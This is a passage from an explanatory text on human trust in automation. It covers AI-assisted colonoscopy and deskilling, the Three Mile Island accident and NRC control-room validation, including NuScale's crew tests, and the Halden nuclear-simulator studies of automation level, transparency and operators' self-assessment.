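Even if AI did cause the fall, the doctors may have formed a habit rather than lost skill. They were switching between days with the aid and days without it. Someone used to waiting for a mark on the screen may search less carefully when no marks can appear, as Skitka's students did when their aid missed an event. Such a habit might disappear after a few weeks without AI, without the retraining that a lost skill would need.

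### A later trial in Norway

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. Yuichi Mori also co-wrote the Polish study. The trial included 5,013 colonoscopies and counted those in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more. This measure does not require a laboratory to confirm that the polyp is an adenoma.

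| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors (adenomas) | 28.4% | – | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors (polyps of 5 mm or more) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced doctors found significantly more polyps with AI. After the AI was removed, their detection rate was almost the same as in the first phase, once adjusted for differences between doctors and patients. The unadjusted rate was higher mostly because the doctors who found the most polyps did more of the colonoscopies in the last phase. The researchers found neither deskilling nor lasting improvement in either group.

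The Norwegian result weakens the case for a general deskilling effect, and its before-and-after comparison covers more than twice as many colonoscopies as the Polish one. But it doesn't flatly contradict the Polish result. The Norwegian measure excludes polyps under 5 mm, which might be the first that a less attentive doctor misses. AI also made no significant difference to the experienced Norwegian doctors while they were using it. If they gave it little attention, they had little opportunity to become dependent on it.

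The Norwegian trial also had no group that worked without AI throughout. The less experienced doctors had on average about 17 months more practice by the last phase than in the first. That extra practice could have hidden some loss of skill, although the researchers found no significant effect of time. A stronger study would introduce AI at randomly chosen centres, keep it out of the others, and compare unaided detection at both over several years.

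### When the user's skill changes

In the pasteurising-plant experiments, operators compared their trust in the machine with their confidence in themselves. Deskilling would change that comparison even if the machine stayed the same.

Suppose a surgeon correctly judges the position of her instrument 90% of the time without navigation, and the navigation system is right 85% of the time. If their errors are independent, the surgeon is right in 61% of the cases where only one of them is, so she should follow her own judgement. If her accuracy falls to 80% after several years of relying on navigation, the system is right in 59% of those cases, and she should follow it instead.

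Her trust in the system may have been calibrated all along, since its accuracy never changed. But if she still thinks she is right 90% of the time, she will overrule the system when she shouldn't. She has also become worse at catching its mistakes. In 1,000 uses, the system is wrong 150 times, and her own judgement would have been right in 135 of those cases at first but only 120 later.

Relying on the machine can therefore make further reliance both more reasonable and more dangerous. To know whether a doctor's reliance is appropriate, a hospital would have to keep measuring how well she works without the machine. Neither colonoscopy study measured trust or self-confidence, so we don't know whether any of the doctors would have noticed a decline in their own performance.

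### What device approval tests

Before selling a medical device, a manufacturer normally has to show that the intended users can operate it safely. It identifies tasks in which a mistake could cause harm, then watches representative users, such as surgeons or nurses, perform them under simulated conditions. US guidance recommends at least 15 people from each user group. This tests people and equipment together, much as aviation's rule on usable cockpits requires.

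Such tests are good at finding common problems but can easily miss rare ones. If users make a dangerous mistake once in every 100 uses, and 15 people each use the device once, there is only a 14% chance that the mistake will occur during the test. In *Analyse seltener Fehler bei der Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion im Operationssaal*, a German analysis of rare errors in the operating room, Geißler, Wedekind and colleagues say manufacturers should look for rare mistakes before a system comes into use and consider when they might become more likely. Their examples, drawn from the international standard on usability, include emergencies, stress and infrequent use of the device.

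Cho and colleagues found that people in a mock operating room felt that more was at stake and interacted more with the system than people who did the same task elsewhere. The two groups' performance did not differ significantly, possibly because the task was so difficult. A manufacturer that tests a device in an ordinary office may therefore misjudge how surgeons will behave with it.

No short test before sale can show how months of use will affect a doctor's skill. That is left to monitoring after sale, which relies heavily on reports of malfunctions and injuries. Those reports might reveal a drill that injures a nerve, but probably not a colonoscopist who has become less observant, because nobody in the room knows when a doctor has missed an adenoma. Budzyń's and Pedersen's groups could look for a decline only because they had records of what doctors found without AI, including from before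 AI was introduced.

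## Nuclear control rooms after Three Mile Island: testing the crew and the room together

Operators in a nuclear power station can't see inside the reactor, so they depend on instruments to know what is happening there. On 28 March 1979, operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania misunderstood one of those instruments, and the reactor's core was badly damaged. The accident led to changes in emergency procedures, training and control rooms. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) now expects anyone who designs a new control room to test it with crews in a simulator.

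### A light that showed a command

The accident began when water stopped flowing to the equipment that removes heat from the reactor's coolant. As the coolant's pressure rose, a relief valve opened at the top of the pressuriser, the tank that controls that pressure. The valve should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open, and coolant escaped for more than two hours.

A light on the control panel showed that the valve had received a signal to close, but not whether it had closed. The Kemeny Commission's *Report Of The President's Commission On The Accident At Three Mile Island* found that the operators relied on this light, believed the valve was shut and did not heed other indications that it was open. The plant had installed the light after the same valve stuck open about a year earlier.

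The light worked as designed. It reliably indicated the command sent to the valve, but not the valve's actual position. The operators trusted it for both, which Lee and See would call low functional specificity. Experience was unlikely to teach them the difference, because the command and the position match when the valve is working.

The operators also overrode a safety system that was working. Emergency pumps had started automatically, but the water level in the pressuriser was high, and the operators feared that it would fill completely. They cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. When the pressuriser leaks at the top, its water level can rise even as the reactor loses water. The Kemeny Commission concluded that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps at full flow.

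The control room made diagnosis harder. More than 100 alarms went off early in the accident, and operators couldn't silence the unimportant ones. Some key indicators were on the back of the control panel, and the printer that logged alarms fell more than an hour behind. The emergency procedure for a stuck valve omitted the fact that coolant would keep escaping until the operators closed a second valve, the block valve.

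A similar incident had occurred in 1977 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A relief valve stuck open, the pressuriser level rose as the pressure fell, and operators wrongly interfered with the emergency pumps. The reactor was at only 9% power, and operators closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. Both the manufacturer and the NRC investigated, but neither told other plants what their operators should do in the same situation.

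### Procedures, training and control rooms

Before the accident, emergency procedures were mostly organised by event. Operators had to work out what had gone wrong, then follow the instructions for that event, so a wrong diagnosis led them to the wrong instructions. After the accident, the industry reorganised these procedures around symptoms.

Under a symptom-based procedure, operators check the conditions that keep the core safe, whatever caused the problem. For example, they might have to keep the emergency pumps running unless the coolant is well below its boiling point. At Three Mile Island, operators following that rule would have kept water flowing into the reactor even while they believed the relief valve was shut.

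Crews still have to make some diagnoses. *What We Have Learned so Far About the Importance of MTO* (Bye, 2017) describes simulated accidents in which coolant leaked through a broken steam-generator tube. Crews had to move from a general diagnostic procedure to one for isolating the leak. When researchers hid the radiation readings that would normally reveal the leak and added other faults, crews took very different paths through the procedures. A symptom-based procedure can protect against a wrong diagnosis, but it still depends on readings that crews can see and interpret.

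The NRC's action plan after the accident also called for better use of simulators in training. The NRC wanted stricter standards for the simulators, guidance on what operators should do in accidents, and data on how they performed. The industry set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations within nine months of the accident and a national training academy in 1985, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Lessons From the 1979 Accident at Three Mile Island*. The academy accredits each plant's training programmes.

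The NRC had existing plants review their control rooms, and its rules for new designs require "state-of-the-art human factor principles". A reviewer applying those principles to Three Mile Island would ask whether the valve light showed the valve's actual position and whether operators could see the important indicators from where they worked.

### What the working rules guard against

Control-room crews also follow rules that guard against ordinary slips. When a supervisor gives an instruction, the operator repeats it back, and the supervisor confirms that the operator has it right. If the supervisor says to close valve 12A and the operator hears 12B, they will discover this before anyone touches a valve. But if 12A is the wrong valve to close, repeating the instruction won't reveal the mistake.

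Operators also mark their place in a written procedure, for example by circling a step when they start it and crossing it out when they finish. If an alarm interrupts them, they can see where to resume. This guards against skipping a step or doing it twice, but a crossed-out step may still have been done badly.

For important actions, a second person checks that the first has selected the right equipment, or separately confirms its position afterwards. Suppose an operator selects the wrong valve once in 1,000 times, and a checker misses one such error in 20. If their mistakes are independent, a wrong selection will go uncaught once in 20,000 times.

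That protection disappears if both people rely on the same misleading instrument, as it does for two pilots who read the same faulty display. A second operator at Three Mile Island could have looked at the valve light and confirmed in good faith that the valve was shut.

### How validation works

NRC staff use NUREG-0711, *Human Factors Engineering Program Review Model*, to review how well a plant's design suits the people who will run it. O'Hara, Higgins and colleagues wrote the current version (2012). For much of a review, staff compare displays and controls with written guidelines. Integrated system validation then tests whether the equipment, software, procedures and crew work safely together.

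The NRC expects a company seeking approval to take these steps:

1. **Choose scenarios.** They should cover normal operation, faults and serious accidents, and should not favour easy or familiar events.
2. **Prepare the simulator.** It should reproduce the whole control room, including its alarms, lighting and noise, and respond as fast as the real plant would. The company checks this before the tests.
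3. **Select and train crews.** Participants should resemble the plant's future staff, such as licensed operators. They should not be designers or people chosen for their skill. They train until their performance is stable, but do not practise the test scenarios.
4. **Decide what to measure and what counts as acceptable.** Some measures determine whether the design passes, while others help explain problems.
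5. **Run the tests and analyse the results.** The company gives each crew a similar range of scenarios and allows a margin for performance that varies more in real life.
6. **Correct the defects.** It must resolve any that caused a failure on a pass/fail measure before the design is accepted. It would normally check each correction with the same method that exposed the defect.

The guide lists six types of measure. The examples below show how each might apply to a stuck relief valve.

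| Type of measure | Possible example |
|---|---|
| Plant performance | Whether water continues to cover the core |
| Main tasks | How long the crew take to close the block valve |
| Tasks involving the interface | How long they take to find the right display |
| Situation awareness | Whether they know that the relief valve is open |
| Workload | How demanding they find the situation |
| Physical factors | Whether they can see the displays and reach the controls |

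The guide makes crew coordination one of the test's objectives but has no separate type of measure for teamwork. Observers can record teamwork when they assess how the crew carry out their tasks.

The standard for a good result can come from an engineering requirement, an existing control room, a group of earlier systems or expert judgement. An engineering requirement is usually the clearest. If the core will be uncovered in 20 minutes, the crew must act before then, regardless of how well they think they are doing.

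Validation also tests the assumptions about operators in a plant's risk analysis. Boeing got this kind of assumption wrong when it certified the 737 MAX.

### NuScale's validation

NuScale, an American reactor company, wanted six licensed operators to run 12 small reactors from one control room. According to Nuclear Engineering International, the company tested this staffing plan in August 2016 with two crews, each of which completed three difficult scenarios, and planned a full validation four times larger.

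The full validation took place in 2018. NRC's *Human Factors Engineering*, part of the agency's evaluation of the design, says NuScale selected 22 participants. Nine had held commercial operating licences, eight had worked in commercial or naval nuclear plants without such a licence, and five were engineers with no operating experience. They had nine weeks of classroom training and ten weeks in the simulator. At least two crews were to complete each scenario.

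NuScale's operators did well on the main measures:

- In every trial, they completed the actions that mattered most to safety in no more than 28% of the time available. NuScale had set a limit of 75% for tasks that directly prevented core damage or a large release of radiation.
- Their workload was generally low and their situation awareness high. When a score crossed a warning threshold, NuScale interviewed the operators to find out why.
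- They made several errors, but none affected safety or involved operating the wrong equipment.

The NRC found the time margin reassuring because an operator who failed at first could probably try twice more. This reasoning holds for a slip, such as opening the wrong display. But an operator who has misunderstood the situation may repeat the mistake, or not realise that she needs to act at all.

NUREG-0711 says that the people who run the validation test should never have worked on the design. NuScale made an important departure from this guidance by using some of its designers as observers. It argued that they would recognise where the control room fell short of its aims. That is plausible, but designers also have more reason than others to excuse the problems they find. NuScale added two independent observers, kept their notes and used objective criteria to identify the most serious defects.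 The NRC accepted this arrangement.

In 2019, the NRC audited how NuScale had recorded and ranked the defects. NuScale gave top priority to defects that could affect safety, which it had to resolve before completing the validation. The next level covered defects that could affect how well the plant ran, which NuScale had to resolve before handing the design over to a plant's owner.

### What can a few crews prove?

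NRC staff worried that two crews per scenario might be too few to reveal problems with the design or to predict how safely other crews would operate the plant. They cited *Integrated System Validation*, by O'Hara, Stubler and colleagues, which says the right number of crews depends on several factors, including how much the plant's safety relies on what people do.

A simple calculation shows why the staff were concerned. If a proportion p of all crews would fail a scenario, the chance that n independent crews all pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

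p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Crews tested, none of which fails | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Chance of seeing at least one failure if 10% of crews would fail |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 19% |
| 3 | 63% | 27% |
| 10 | 26% | 65% |
| 30 | 10% | 96% |
| 59 | 5% | 99.8% |

If three crews are tested and all pass, a company can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is no higher than 63%. That figure is an upper limit, not an estimate of the likely rate. To lower the limit to 5%, the company would need 59 crews to pass without a failure, and to lower it to 1%, about 300.

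Combining scenarios can lower the upper limit on the failure rate. If NuScale's validation was exactly four times the size of its staffing trial, it had 24 runs, and 24 independent runs with no failures would give an upper limit of about 12%. But runs by the same crew are not independent, because a crew that misunderstands a display in one scenario may do so again in another. A low average failure rate could also hide one scenario that most crews would fail, much as an autopilot's average can hide its poor performance in icing.

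### What else validation rests on

Defenders of small validations can reply that a count of passes and failures ignores most of the evidence. A crew that finishes a task in a quarter of the available time is more reassuring than one that finishes with seconds to spare. Observers can also see how the crew reached its decisions, and whether it understood the plant or was lucky.

These measures help, but the response times of crews who understand a problem are weak evidence of how often other crews will misunderstand it. At Three Mile Island, the operators left the valve open because they thought it was shut, not because they were slow.

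Measures of understanding may not be reliable either. In *The Specificity of Metacognition in Nuclear Process Control*, Demas tested several measures on recently retired operators in a full-scope simulator. Ratings of workload and task performance varied with scenario difficulty, as they should, but a measure of situation awareness did not, and it showed no correlation with the other measures of performance. NuScale combined questionnaires with expert observation, so it depended less on any one measure.

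A validation also follows years of work that includes task analysis, display checks and smaller trials with operators, which should remove many defects before the final test. But expert predictions can be badly wrong. Bye describes a study in which instructors at a nuclear plant expected its licensed crews to complete a set of emergency actions in time, because the crews were well trained in the general scenario. The researchers had added a failed electrical panel, and none of the crews completed the actions in time. The plant then introduced more specific training.

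That example also shows that a few failures can be strong evidence against a confident prediction. If each crew really had a 90% chance of success, three independent crews would all fail only once in 1,000 tests. A few successes, however, can't establish that failures are rare. Small validations can also find common defects, as usability tests for medical devices do. A display that misleads half of all crews has an 88% chance of misleading at least one of three.

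NuScale also argued that its reactors depend very little on operators. In the accidents the plant must be designed to withstand, automatic systems put the reactor in a safe state and keep it there for at least 72 hours without anyone's help. The NRC agreed that an operator's failure to act could not undermine the safety analysis for these accidents, because the analysis did not rely on operators to act.

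This is a good reason to accept less evidence about crews, but it doesn't show that they will perform well. It makes the safety case depend more on the equipment, and it doesn't by itself rule out harm from a wrong action. The NRC saw no apparent errors of this kind in the validation but acknowledged that such a small test was unlikely to reveal them.

### The NRC's simulator research

The NRC also runs its own experiments. In 2012, it began a project to buy a low-cost simulator and set up a research programme, the Human Performance Test Facility. The NRC says much of its human factors guidance is based on research in other fields, such as aviation and defence, and on experience at nuclear plants, with only limited evidence from nuclear experiments. The programme tests novices as well as former operators because it is hard to get enough licensed crews for controlled experiments.

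*Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6* (Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments that measured trust directly. Participants worked as reactor operators in three-person crews and followed simulated emergency procedures. The experiments compared two levels of automation: management by consent, in which the automation acts only after the operator approves, and management by exception, in which it acts unless the operator stops it.

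Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the two levels overall. The higher level sped up some responses, but it did not consistently reduce workload and sometimes increased it, particularly on simpler tasks. An operator who has to step in before the automation acts may feel more hurried than one who can make it wait.

Participants' general attitudes to automation, measured beforehand, predicted how they used and judged it. In the study of Army aviators, by contrast, a general tendency to trust automation did not predict its use. The NRC study suggests that training might need to address people who expect automation to be perfect. The two versions' equal trust ratings don't show whether participants' trust in either was calibrated.

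Halden researchers came closer to testing calibration in another study, which they ran with the NRC at its training centre in Chattanooga. Operators used a computerised procedure that checked whether the plant met each condition and displayed a green tick or a red cross. According to Bye, when the automatic check failed, operators often missed the error and accepted the wrong recommendation. This happened mainly with green ticks. Operators were more critical of red crosses, although both symbols carried the same amount of information.

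The study was short and had few participants, but it found that operators questioned the computerised procedure's crosses more than its ticks. This is a risk because a false tick can lead a crew to think they have nothing left to check, much as the valve light did at Three Mile Island. A single rating of trust in the procedure would not show this difference.

### Current guidance and the place of trust

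Revision 3 of NUREG-0711, from November 2012, appears to be the latest version. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (2016), which tells staff how to review an application, is not binding, so an applicant can use another method if it explains how that method satisfies the regulations. The research on trust and automation is not regulatory guidance, but NRC staff can use it when they decide whether to change the rules.

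The NRC can also approve a design before its control room has been validated. In 2025 it approved a later NuScale design, the US460, although the control-room design was not yet complete. It judged that the design process was sound and that later inspections and tests would confirm whether operators could keep the plant safe. The approval therefore depends partly on work that NuScale or a future plant owner still has to do.

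Neither the guide's list of measures nor the NRC's account of NuScale's validation includes a measure of trust. The closest measure is situation awareness, which the guide defines as how well operators' understanding of the plant matches its actual condition. Measuring situation awareness avoids the units problem that affects trust ratings, because if an operator says that a valve is shut, researchers can check her answer against the simulator.

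In *Exploring Automation Awareness in Nuclear Power Plant Control Rooms*, Laitio, Savioja and Lappalainen (2013) define "automation awareness" as knowing what the automation is doing, what this means for the plant and what it will do next. They expect operators with this awareness to be able to step in when needed. It could also help operators calibrate their trust, but it is not the same as trust. An operator might know exactly what an automatic pump controller is doing and still rely on it too much because she overestimates how often it works.

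A validation could test calibration more directly without a new questionnaire. Each crew would face one scenario in which a valve indicator was correct and another in which it showed the valve shut while the pressure and other readings showed it open. Researchers would record what each crew believed, which other readings they checked and how soon they acted. A crew with well-calibrated trust would use the indicator when it was right and notice when the other readings contradicted it. If the indicator were never wrong, a crew that checked it carefully and a crew that believed it blindly could get the same score.

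## The Halden simulator experiments: trust, self-assessment and automation in nuclear crews

Researchers in Halden, Norway, study how professional nuclear operators work with automation in simulated power plants. Some of their experiments have measured operators' trust, and others have tested the well-known prediction that automation helps people with routine work but leaves them less able to cope when it fails.

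### Licensed crews in a laboratory

Norway's Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) runs the Halden research, and member organisations from twelve countries pay for it, according to IFE's *OECD NEA Halden HTO Project*. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, list nine experiments between 1997 and 2009. The first was about trust in automation, and later ones dealt with computerised procedures, teamwork and operators who lose track of what the automation is doing. Most took place in HAMMLAB, Halden's simulator laboratory.

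Halden collects its data mainly from licensed crews, who already know how the plant behaves and how operators are supposed to run it, unlike the students in the pasteurising-plant experiments. Such crews are hard to get, so small samples are a recurring problem. NEA's *Halden Human Technology Organisation (HTO) Project* reports that one crew took part in HAMMLAB studies in 2022 and seven in 2023, while researchers collected data from three more at power plants' own training simulators.

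### Trust and judging one's own performance

An operator has to judge her own performance as well as the machines'. If she wrongly thinks she has a fault under control, she may stop looking for what she has missed. *Trust in automation and meta-cognitive accuracy in NPP operating crews*, a Halden study, used simulator data to examine whether operators' trust in automation was related to their meta-cognitive accuracy, which is how accurately they judged their own performance.

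Trust and accuracy were highly correlated in knowledge-based scenarios, where operators have to reason from their understanding of the plant, but uncorrelated in rule-based scenarios, where they can apply a known rule or procedure. Operators with high trust overestimated their own performance, those with low trust underestimated it, and those with intermediate trust judged it realistically.

Suppose three operators each deserve a score of 70 out of 100. The one with high trust gives herself 85, the one with intermediate trust 70, and the one with low trust 55. Their errors of +15, 0 and −15 rise with trust but average zero, so the average alone would wrongly suggest that these operators judge themselves well.

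The correlation relates trust to operators' judgements of themselves, not to the automation's reliability, so it does not show that intermediate trust is the right amount. High trust is correct if the automation nearly always works, and an operator whose trust is perfectly calibrated could still overrate her own work.

### What could explain the correlation?

The Halden researchers interpret the result as a sign that trust affects self-assessment, which is plausible. An operator who trusts an automatic controller might see a steady water level and take it as evidence that she is managing the plant well. In a rule-based scenario, she could compare her actions with the procedure, so she would be less likely to misjudge her own performance.

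Self-assessment could also influence trust, since an operator who thinks a scenario has gone well may give the automation some of the credit. Or both judgements may reflect a habit of giving high ratings. That habit should also appear in rule-based scenarios, which counts against this explanation, unless following a procedure makes it obvious to operators how well they have done.

Differences in actual performance could produce the same pattern. Overestimation is the gap between self-rated and actual performance. If operators with high trust check less and perform worse, they will overestimate themselves even if they rate themselves the same as everyone else.

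An experiment could narrow this down by giving randomly chosen crews more reliable automation, then measuring their trust, their performance and how well they thought they had performed. Researchers would still have to separate the effect of trust from the effect of the better automation.

The finding also matters for Gao and Lee's model, in which an operator's preference for automation is her trust in it minus her self-confidence. If an operator who trusts the automation too much also tends to overrate her own performance, the two errors may cancel. She might then divide the work sensibly between herself and the machine but underestimate the chance that both will get something wrong.

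### Does more automation make failures worse?

The degree of automation is how much of the work a computerised procedure does. It might only display the steps, or it might also check whether the plant meets each condition, or carry out the steps itself. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues expect that as the degree of automation increases, people perform better and have less to do while the automation works. But they also expect people to become less aware of what the system is doing, and so to do worse when the automation fails than people who had less help. They call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder.

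Suppose, as an invented example, that crews with a highly automated system succeed 99% of the time when it works and 50% when it fails. With a less automated system, the figures are 95% and 80%. The highly automated system gives more successes overall if it fails less than about 12% of the time. It may still be the worse choice if failures tend to happen during accidents, when success matters most.

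An earlier meta-analysis by some of the same researchers supported the prediction. It combined 18 studies that varied the degree of automation and measured either situation awareness or performance after an unexpected failure. Higher degrees of automation went with better routine performance and lower workload, but with poorer situation awareness and worse performance after a failure. Wickens and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex settings.

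### Looking for operators who were out of the loop

Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed four nuclear simulator experiments that could help fill this gap. In one from 2009, the automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power and did basic monitoring. The operators, who were not used to automation that controlled the whole plant, had to help when something failed. The researchers expected this much automation to put the operators "out of the loop", meaning they would lose touch with the process and struggle to take over.

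To find these events, they first looked for unusually poor awareness or task performance, then used video, simulator logs and interviews to examine what had happened. During the sessions, an expert had also pressed buttons to record when the crew seemed to go out of the loop and when it returned. The researchers identified 17 probable events. After experts examined these, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred.

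This evidence is useful because the researchers were looking specifically for the problem. But in discarding doubtful cases, they may also have discarded real ones. The experiment varied staffing, displays and scenario difficulty at the same time, so it did not isolate the effect of more or less automation.

A more basic difficulty is measuring how automated a scenario is. In a 1998 experiment, two process experts and a nuclear engineer had classified six realistic scenarios by their degree of automation. When Jamieson and Skraaning tried to reproduce those classifications from records of what the automatic devices and the operators had done, they found that almost any classification was possible, depending on the formula.

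If one scenario has 40 brief automatic actions that last ten minutes altogether, and another has ten that last an hour, the first is more automated by number and the second by duration. Jamieson and Skraaning ask whether the level of automation is an abstraction with no basis in reality. That may go too far, because although whole scenarios are difficult to rank, it is much easier to rank versions of a single procedure in which the computer takes over more and more of the steps.

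### The two procedure experiments

The other two experiments, both from 2002, compared versions of computerised procedures. One used a simulator belonging to the French electricity company EDF, and the other used HAMMLAB.

| | EDF simulator | HAMMLAB |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | More efficient with automation: F(2,10) = 6.80, p < 0.014 | Not measured |
| Performance during a fault | No significant effect | No significant effect |
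| Workload | No significant effect | No significant effect |
| Situation awareness | No significant effect | Higher with more automation: F(3,63) = 2.68, p = 0.05 |
| Operators' ratings of cooperation with the automation | – | Worse with more automation: F(3,63) = 14.69, p = 0.01 |
| Operators' ratings of out-of-the-loop problems | – | Worse with more automation: F(3,63) = 5.12, p < 0.01 |

(F compares the differences between versions with the variation that those differences don't explain. The numbers in brackets depend on how many versions and participants there were.)

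Jamieson and Skraaning's presentation is inconsistent about who took part in the EDF experiment. Its summary table lists licensed operators, but according to its discussion of the results, participants were mostly engineers, worked alone and did not have to use the computerised procedures. The published paper, *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2019), does not settle this, because it describes a single experiment with licensed crews, and its results match those from HAMMLAB. The more specific description of the EDF participants is probably right, so only the HAMMLAB experiment should count as evidence about licensed crews.

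The EDF experiment was also very small. If each participant used all three versions of the procedure, the F statistic implies six participants. That was enough to detect a large improvement in routine work, but the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect on performance during a fault.

The statistics on situation awareness in the HAMMLAB experiment also call for caution. Jamieson and Skraaning report effect sizes of 0.41 for cooperation and 0.20 for out-of-the-loop problems, which fit the F values. For situation awareness they report 0.30, but an F of 2.68 would normally correspond to about 0.11. The p-value for cooperation is also inconsistent with its F of 14.69, which implies a p-value far below 0.01. The paper treats the rise in situation awareness as contradicting the prediction, but these inconsistencies make that finding look less secure.

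### The critics' case

Wickens and colleagues object that the HAMMLAB experiment wasn't a proper test. While crews were using the computerised procedure to test the plant's pressure relief system, a relief valve failed to close, but the procedure kept running and gave no wrong advice. A more automated procedure might well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, but that wouldn't show what happens when the procedure itself is wrong.

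They also criticise the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and researchers compared these ratings with those of experts. An operator can know that the position of a relief valve is important without knowing whether the valve is open, which is what the operators at Three Mile Island needed to know.

The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could test only part of the prediction. Wickens and colleagues argue that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to operators' own ratings, which got worse with more automation, as the prediction suggests.

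Their last objection is that eight crews may have been too few to reveal an effect on performance, and a simple calculation supports them. When eight crews each try two versions of a procedure, researchers have an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the average difference is about 1.15 times the standard deviation of the differences across crews. Many smaller differences would matter in a real control room.

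### The authors' answer

Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *The Harder They Fall* (2020) and kept their sceptical conclusion. They accepted that the original comparison of response times and task performance may have lacked statistical power, so they added data from two more scenarios in the same series. They calculated that the larger analysis had 94% power, and they still found no significant effect on response time (p = 0.78) or task performance (p = 0.70). This largely answers the objection about sample size, although the analysis could still have missed an effect smaller than the one it was designed to detect.

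Their answer on the valve is less complete. When the valve stuck, the plant no longer met the conditions for the next step, so the automated procedure could not continue. The operators lost its help, but they could see that it had stopped. They would find it harder to notice a failure if the procedure carried on and gave wrong advice.

Halden's Chattanooga study came closer to that situation. Its operators often accepted a computerised procedure's false ticks. A full test of the prediction would also need a less automated version for comparison.

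Jamieson and Skraaning have defended their measure of awareness by noting that interrupting a realistic scenario to question operators can disturb their work, and that no measure has become an accepted standard for process control. They also suggest that operators may have disliked the more automated versions because those versions were unfamiliar. These points are reasonable, but they don't show that operators with more automation knew the plant's current state better.

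The critics are right that the HAMMLAB experiment can't refute the whole prediction. But the criticism doesn't refute Jamieson and Skraaning's narrower claim that researchers have not shown the pattern reliably in realistic work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, they question why guidance for designers depends on a model whose predictions are so uncertain. A designer who relied on it might give operators extra manual work to keep them alert, without good evidence that this would help them in an emergency.

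### Showing operators what the automation is doing

Another way to help operators is to make automation transparent, which means letting them see directly what it is responsible for, what it is doing and what effect it has. For example, a display might show the water level that a controller is trying to maintain, the actual level and how far the controller has opened a valve. An operator could then see that the valve was fully open but the level was still falling. In Lee and See's terms, this would let her base her trust on information about the automation's process and performance.

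Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, report three experiments with licensed crews in a full-scope simulator. The first two tested more transparent component-level automation, including controllers, which regulate variables such as temperature and pressure, and interlocks, which block unsafe actions. The results appeared to confirm that transparency improves operators' performance.

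The third experiment did not replicate those benefits. In that experiment, the automation carried out procedures, and separate displays showed what it was doing. The type of automation might explain the difference. An operator supervising a controller mainly needs to compare a target with a reading, while an operator supervising an automated procedure has to follow a sequence of decisions and judge whether each one suits the situation. But the displays also differed, so the experiments can't show whether transparency is less useful for procedures or these particular displays were less effective.

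Skraaning and Jamieson list more appropriate trust among the expected benefits of transparency, but better performance doesn't prove that trust became better calibrated. An operator might respond faster because the display makes a fault obvious, without changing her general opinion of the automation.

### Trust ratings and physiological measures

In *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, Schreck, Matthews and colleagues (2025) measured trust and workload outside Halden, in students with no experience as operators. The students worked alone through an emergency procedure with the same two levels of automation as in the NRC's trust experiments. These were management by consent, which waits for the operator's approval, and management by exception, which does not.

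Participants completed a trust questionnaire and several workload ratings. The researchers also recorded electrical activity in the brain and heart, and used ultrasound and near-infrared light to monitor blood flow and oxygen in the brain. Each of the main comparisons of workload ratings included between 35 and 44 people.

More automation had mixed effects on workload. Overall workload on the main questionnaire did not differ significantly, at 22 out of 100 under management by consent and 25 under management by exception. Participants felt more hurried under management by exception, rating time pressure at 28 compared with 19 under management by consent. But they also responded about 19% faster to a second task, which suggests they had more attention to spare.

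One physiological measure differed significantly between the two levels, but it also varied widely between people. For checking tasks, its standard deviation was almost twice its average. Such a measure may detect a difference across a group without showing how hard any one operator is working. It is even less useful for judging how much she trusts the automation, since effort, time pressure and worry can all affect the body.

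The trust questionnaire gave a clearer result. People who generally trusted automation more also trusted this system more, with correlations of 0.37 under management by consent and 0.43 under management by exception. General trust in automation therefore accounted for about 14% and 18% of the variation in trust in the system, respectively. The study of Army aviators found a similar link.

These correlations suggest that trust depends partly on the person, not only on what the machine does. This makes poor calibration more likely, because the machine's reliability doesn't depend on who is using it.

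Schreck and colleagues also compared their results with an earlier experiment in which novices worked in crews of three without automation. Overall workload was lower in the new study, at 22 compared with 31. Automation, working alone, or both may have reduced it. Ratings of the effort of listening to speech fell from 70 to 10, probably because participants had no crewmates to talk to.

### What counts as an automation failure?

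The dispute over the stuck valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to study automation failure itself. *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) argues that definitions which are too narrow or too broad limit how well models of human performance can explain what happens. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, distinguishes three kinds of problem that automation can cause:

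- Elementary failures occur in the automation itself, such as a programming error or a loss of power.
- Systemic failures involve the automation's connections with the rest of the plant. A faulty sensor might feed it wrong data, or two automatic systems might work against each other.
- Interaction breakdowns arise from how people and automation work together, for example when a display hides what the automation is doing.

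The distinction mattered in the Boeing 737 MAX accidents. Skraaning points out that the automation worked as its designers intended but became uncontrollable when it received unreliable data. Testing only for broken software would have missed the problem.

The definition of failure also affects whether an operator's trust looks calibrated. Suppose an automatic controller's software has never failed in 1,000 runs, but bad sensor data made the controller do the wrong thing in 50 of them. An operator who expects it to work 95% of the time trusts it too little if only software faults count, but her trust is calibrated if every wrong action counts. The second standard is more useful to her because she has to deal with the result whatever caused it. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, likewise sees parallels between the difficulties of defining automation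 failure and trust in automation.

### Small reactors and hidden faults

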